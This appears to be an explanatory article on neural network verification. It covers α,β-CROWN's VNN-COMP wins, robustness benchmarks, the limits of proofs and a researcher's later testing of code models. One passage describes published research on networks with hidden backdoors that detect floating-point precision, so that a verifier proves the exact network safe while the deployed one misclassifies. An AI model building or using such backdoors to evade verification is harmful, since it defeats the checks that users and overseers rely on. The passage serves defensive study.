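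The three CIFAR-10 networks and 300 properties from the β-CROWN test form a benchmark called oval20. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to settle all 300, and it averaged less than 5 seconds on each network. On Base, the average time fell from 118 seconds to 4, and the number of branches from 208,018 to 2,581. On its own, the MIP solver averaged 336 seconds on Base and timed out on 3% of the properties, even with splitting and tight ranges from α-CROWN.

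The oval21 benchmark is harder because its designers chose a separate radius for each image to make every property challenging. It has 30 properties, and an attack found violations of three, so at most 27 could be proved. GCP-CROWN proved 23 within the 12-minute limit for each, while the best 2021 competition tools had proved 11. (The paper's text gives 22, but its results table gives 23, which matches the four reported timeouts.) The gains were smaller on the adversarially trained networks, with verified accuracy on the MNIST network rising from 70.5% to 72%.

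### The competition

Zhang, Xu, Wang and others combined these methods in a tool, α,β-CROWN, and entered it in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. In the first competition in 2020, teams ran their own tools and reported the results. Since 2021, the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented machines of roughly equal cost (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*).

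A test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, which normally has a total time limit of six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout. In 2021 and 2022 a wrong answer cost 100 points and the fastest tools earned small bonuses. By 2025 the penalty was 150 points and there was no speed bonus. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A tool's overall score is the sum of its scaled scores.

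α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The table gives its scores for three of those years, using the main set of benchmarks (called the regular track in 2025 and 2026):

| Year | Maximum score | α,β-CROWN | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 800 | 779.7 | VeriNet, 705.0 |
| 2025 | 1,600 | 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 |
| 2026 | 2,400 | 2,344.0 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |

In 2021 the organisers also published a score of 779.2, calculated by subtracting start-up time differently. The raw scores rose because the number of benchmarks grew from 8 to 24. α,β-CROWN has consistently earned 97–98% of the maximum, while the runner-up's share has risen from 88% to 95%.

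In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 regular-track instances, and the organisers marked none of its answers incorrect. In July 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, and they marked one result as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Vibecheck solved 3,108. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimisation.

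### Wang's part and later additions

Wang was on the team for at least the first two wins. The 2021 report lists Wang, Zhang and Xu as equal contributors, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists Wang as one of eight developers. He was not on the 2025 and 2026 teams, whose members were all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with Zhang as faculty adviser.

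Those later teams still list β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN among the tool's core techniques. Competing tools have also relied partly on β-CROWN for their bounds, including OVAL, which shared third place in 2021, and Bright, a University of Kent verifier that came seventh in 2026.

Other researchers have since added several components to α,β-CROWN. GenBaB extends branch and bound to functions other than ReLU, and BICCOS adds more cutting planes. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints, many of them already produced by bound propagation, to remove parts of the input region that are already proved or irrelevant to the current case, and to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. Both steps run on the GPU. The α,β-CROWN team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that Clip-and-Verify can cut running time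 by more than half when verifying neural networks used to prove that a control system is stable.

### What the ranking can show

Six years of wins on changing benchmarks are strong evidence that α,β-CROWN is the best general-purpose neural network verifier. But a score of 100 on a benchmark only means that no other tool did better. In 2021, for example, OVAL scored 100 on oval21 by settling 14 of the 30 instances.

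The overall ranking also favors tools that enter many benchmarks. In 2021 the tool nnenum came first on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks but eighth overall, because it entered only four benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved the same 185 ACAS Xu instances as nnenum but came sixth on that benchmark because it earned fewer speed bonuses. For someone who needs to verify one small control network, the results for similar networks are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking.

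Participants propose many of the benchmarks, and in recent years they have also voted on which ones belong in the regular track. Many instances are fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple 2026 entry that runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances. Other instances were chosen because they are hard for α,β-CROWN in particular. For one 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of verifiably trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994, and 18 of the benchmark's 60 instances came from those timeouts.

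Scores from different years can't measure absolute progress because the tests change. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and properties became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022.

The competition also can't catch every false proof. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, they accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. If a tool declares a false property proved and no other tool finds a counterexample, the first tool earns 10 points. One partial safeguard is the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose 100 instances encode logic puzzles with known answers.

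## What the proofs cover, and Wang's work on code models, 2021–2026

When a sound verifier proves a property, no input in the stated set can violate it. But the guarantee covers only the specified property, and it applies to a mathematical model of the network rather than the machine that runs it.

### Choosing the property

Most robustness proofs cover only a small box around one image. Verified accuracy counts such proofs over a test set, so it predicts robustness on new inputs only if they resemble the test set. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, point out that security data often don't meet this condition. Malware and spam keep changing, and attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test set.

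They therefore trained classifiers to satisfy global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. These properties compare two inputs, x and x′. Monotonicity, for example, requires that if x′ is identical to x except for a larger value of one chosen feature, x′ scores at least as high as x. The table gives their five properties for a classifier of Twitter spam accounts, where a higher score means a more suspicious account. "Cheap" features are those a spammer can easily change, such as the number of tweets.

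| Property | Requirement for every possible account |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Following more people never lowers the score, and having more followers never raises it |
| Stability | Changing one cheap feature by any amount moves the score by at most 8 |
| High confidence | If the classifier is at least 98% sure an account is spam, changing one cheap feature can't clear it |
| Redundancy | Clearing such an account takes changes to cheap features from at least two different groups |
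| Small neighbourhood | Changing every feature by up to 10% of its standard deviation moves the score by at most 5 |

The choice of features draws on evidence about what evasion costs. Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers. A spammer who wants a lower score from the follower-count feature therefore has to pay more for an account.

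These classifiers add up the scores of simple rules and are not neural networks. In a classifier for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, one rule subtracts 1.99 if the site does not use WebAssembly, a fast code format, and runs at most one background worker. Because each rule is either on or off, an integer programming solver can represent two arbitrary inputs at once and search for a pair that violates the property. In one example, it found that a site with one worker scored higher than the same site with three. Training then adds a constraint that excludes this violation, and the process repeats until the solver proves that none remain. The method can fail to find a suitable classifier, but it produced all 15 that the researchers report.

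The classifiers with guarantees were less accurate and took longer to train. The spam-account classifier with all five properties caught 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for a standard tree-based classifier, and its false-positive rate was 2.4% instead of 2.3%. For mining websites, the combined properties raised false positives from 0.3% to 3.2%. Median training time was 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, while the standard classifier took a minute. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks against attacks on the same properties, but further attacks produced violations in every network trained for spam links.

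A verifier can prove that a neural network satisfies a property over a whole input space if the space is small enough. Kaulen and colleagues describe cersyve, a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark with nine control tasks that have two to six state variables each. Each network combines a controller, a model of how the system moves, and a "safety certificate" that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove, for every state within fixed bounds, that no state marked safe breaks the safety rule and that one step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state then stays safe indefinitely, provided that it moves as the model predicts. Andrew Yates, the developer of alabsystems' *ny*, an open-source verifier inspired by α,β-CROWN, has used it to prove five of the nine systems safe in this way.

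A global property still rules out only the harms its author thought of, and any property can be too strict. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples from α,β-CROWN in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025) and found some that a person would not call mistakes. For instance, one handwritten 0 also looked like a 6, and the network changed its answer to 6. They checked the counterexamples for two networks by hand and counted 79 of 695 (11%) for the MNIST network and 35 of 615 (6%) for the CIFAR-10 network as not real errors. (The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match these counts.) Most of the counterexamples were real errors, but a failed proof does not always mean the network needs fixing.

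### The size of the networks

In the β-CROWN paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that branch-and-bound verifiers were "still limited to relatively small models far from the ImageNet scale". Their method was guaranteed to be complete only for ReLU networks, and they had considered only simple limits on how far each input could change and tested it only on image classifiers.

By 2025 the competition covered a wider range of networks. The largest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network is much easier to verify when few of its inputs can vary. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only one pixel out of the 150,528 input values. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

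Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two vision transformers to the competition but deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by only 1/255.

The benchmark closest to chatbots is safeNLP. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. A separate language model first converts each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark represents as a list of 30 numbers. Each network takes this list as input and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, with about 4,000 parameters in total. CodeGen-16B, a code-writing model that Wang tested in 2022, has about four million times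 as many parameters.

To build each property, the benchmark's designers changed letters and words in a sentence and used a chatbot to paraphrase it. They then drew the smallest box that contained the embeddings of all the variants. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in that box, including at points that correspond to no tested sentence. The proof does not cover the model that produces the embeddings, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. It also does not cover replies, so a chatbot that uses the classifier could correctly recognise the question "Are you a robot?" and still answer no.

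### Rounding errors, bugs and checkable proofs

Rounding also makes the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

This affected the scoring of VNN-COMP 2025. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of a violation. Excluding SobolBox, a sampling tool that does not attempt sound proofs, 7 results were marked incorrect or lacking a counterexample under the strict scoring and 58 under the looser one. α,β-CROWN had none under either. Some of the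 extra 51 may be correct proofs of properties that hold by less than a millionth, but a margin that small offers little protection on real hardware.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. They built networks with hidden backdoors that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour in a chosen environment. In exact arithmetic the backdoor stays inactive, so a verifier can correctly prove the mathematical network safe while the deployed one misclassifies most inputs. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. ReluVal's outward rounding would not prevent this, because it keeps the bounds valid for the exact network but not for every order in which a machine might add the numbers. The attack requires a malicious designer, so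 it matters most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. One possible defence is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error.

A soundness theorem for a verification method also does not rule out bugs in the program that implements it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such bugs using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find. Since a counterexample exists, a verifier that reports a proof must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of the benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes an expanded version with a second type of network.

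A more general solution is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists needs more evidence. In the earlier β-CROWN example, the split constraint was x − y ≥ 0, and a violation would require x − y + 1 ≤ 0. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The proof only has to list the two constraints and their multipliers, both 1. The checker can then confirm the contradiction by arithmetic, without repeating the search for the multipliers.

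*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such certificates to Marabou. If rounding error leads the verifier to produce a false proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The original checker was an ordinary C++ program that might have bugs, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaced it with one whose correctness is formally proved.

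Certificates can be extremely large because a difficult property may need a huge number of cases. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made them 37–82% smaller on average. Few verifiers produce certificates at all. alabsystems can produce them for fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, but turns them off in competition mode so the tool can settle more properties. The VNN-COMP organisers describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. Certificates would catch false proofs like those SoundnessBench tests for, but not the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built, because a certificate about the exact network can be correct even when the network has such a backdoor.

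### Outside the network

A proof about an aircraft network takes the intruder's distance and speed as given. It does not cover a faulty sensor, software that passes on the wrong advisory, or an operator who overrides it.

Researchers can extend a proof to part of a network's surroundings by modelling them. One VNN-COMP benchmark involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's designers attached a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the environment. The verifier can then check a range of positions instead of individual images. But the proof applies only to images that the generator produces, and a real camera may capture something else, such as glare that the generator never learned to imitate.

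Whether such models could ever be good enough is central to a wider dispute about proving advanced AI safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They expect AI to find the proofs, since a simple program can check a proof written by a far more capable system. They also suggest extracting what a network has learned into code that is easier to verify, so their plan does not require running a tool like α,β-CROWN on an enormous network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model.

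Andrew Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to models and not to the physical world, and that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to give strong guarantees about what an AI system will do there. Better methods for finding proofs would not remove this objection, because they don't show that the model or the specification is right. The control systems in cersyve have at most six state variables, far fewer than a model of human society would need.

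These arguments are not Wang's. The β-CROWN paper claims, more modestly, that a verifier can help check certain properties of networks that affect people's lives, and it warns that attackers could use the same tool to find weaknesses.

### Testing code models at Amazon

Wang joined Amazon Web Services (AWS) in May 2022, after summer internships at Baidu, IBM and Microsoft. On his website, he says his work there concerns the "reliability, AI safety, and trustworthiness" of large language models, and that he led robustness research for CodeWhisperer, Amazon's coding assistant. He also lists an interest in using machine learning to solve traditional programming problems.

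At AWS, as in his verification work, Wang studied whether a small change to the input can make a model fail, but he used a different method. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested code-writing models on samples of altered prompts and proved nothing about the alterations they did not try.

A prompt in ReCode contains a function's name and a description of what it should do, and sometimes the first half of its code. The researchers used more than 30 kinds of change that are meant to preserve the meaning:

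- **Descriptions:** typos, synonyms, changes of tense, and paraphrases made by translating the text into German and back.
- **Function names:** changes of style or spelling, such as `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`.
- **Code syntax:** renaming a variable, adding code that never runs, or replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop.
- **Code format:** blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, or a long line split in two.

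In one example, the model InCoder-6B correctly wrote a function to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. When the researchers paraphrased the description, it wrote the opposite test.

The main measure is robust pass. For each kind of change, the researchers generate five random variants of a prompt, and the model gets credit only if its code passes the tests for all five. If a model solves 6 out of 10 original prompts but solves every variant for only 3, its ordinary pass rate is 60%, its robust pass rate is 30%, and its "robust drop" is 50%.

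The published results for each category are stricter still, because the model must succeed on every variant of every kind of change in the category. Descriptions have ten kinds of change with five variants each. If a model had an independent 95% chance of success on each of the 50 variants, it would succeed on all of them only 8% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, so the effect is smaller, but a low score does not mean that a typical change breaks the model.

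Wang and colleagues tested nine models from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families on two standard sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. These are the results for the strongest, the Python-specialised version of CodeGen-16B:

| Change | HumanEval: original | HumanEval: robust | MBPP: original | MBPP: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
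| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

The original scores are higher in the last two rows because those prompts include half of the solution. Syntax changes caused the largest robust drop, averaging 93% on MBPP across the nine models. Larger models did better in absolute terms. Average robust pass rose from 17% for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen to 22% for the 16-billion-parameter version, but the share of answers that changed between right and wrong also rose, from 28% to 36%.

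Five people who knew Python compared samples of original and altered prompts, and for 90% of the pairs a majority judged the meaning exactly the same. At that rate, a set of 50 altered descriptions will probably include some with a different meaning, so part of the drop for descriptions may come from those changes in meaning. The syntax result is more reliable, because rules such as swapping `a<b` for `b>a` preserve what the code does.

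ReCode's "worst-case" measure uses the worst result among the sampled variants. The researchers left deliberate attacks for future work and found that the performance drop grew as they sampled more variants. The robust pass rate is therefore an upper limit on how often a model would still pass under every allowed change, whereas verified accuracy is a lower limit.

In a follow-up, *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CodeGen models on altered prompts and raised their average robust pass rate from 14.79% to 21.74%. The robust drop for syntax changes fell from 95.02% to 54.95%, again measured by testing rather than proof.

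Wang's professional profile, the only source for these posts, lists later positions on Meta's Llama team in 2024 and at Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. His recent research is still about code models. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training Meta's Llama-3.1 by reinforcement learning to write code in one programming language did not improve its performance in others, and sometimes made it worse. When they first trained the model on equivalent programs in several languages, the reinforcement learning carried over better to other languages.
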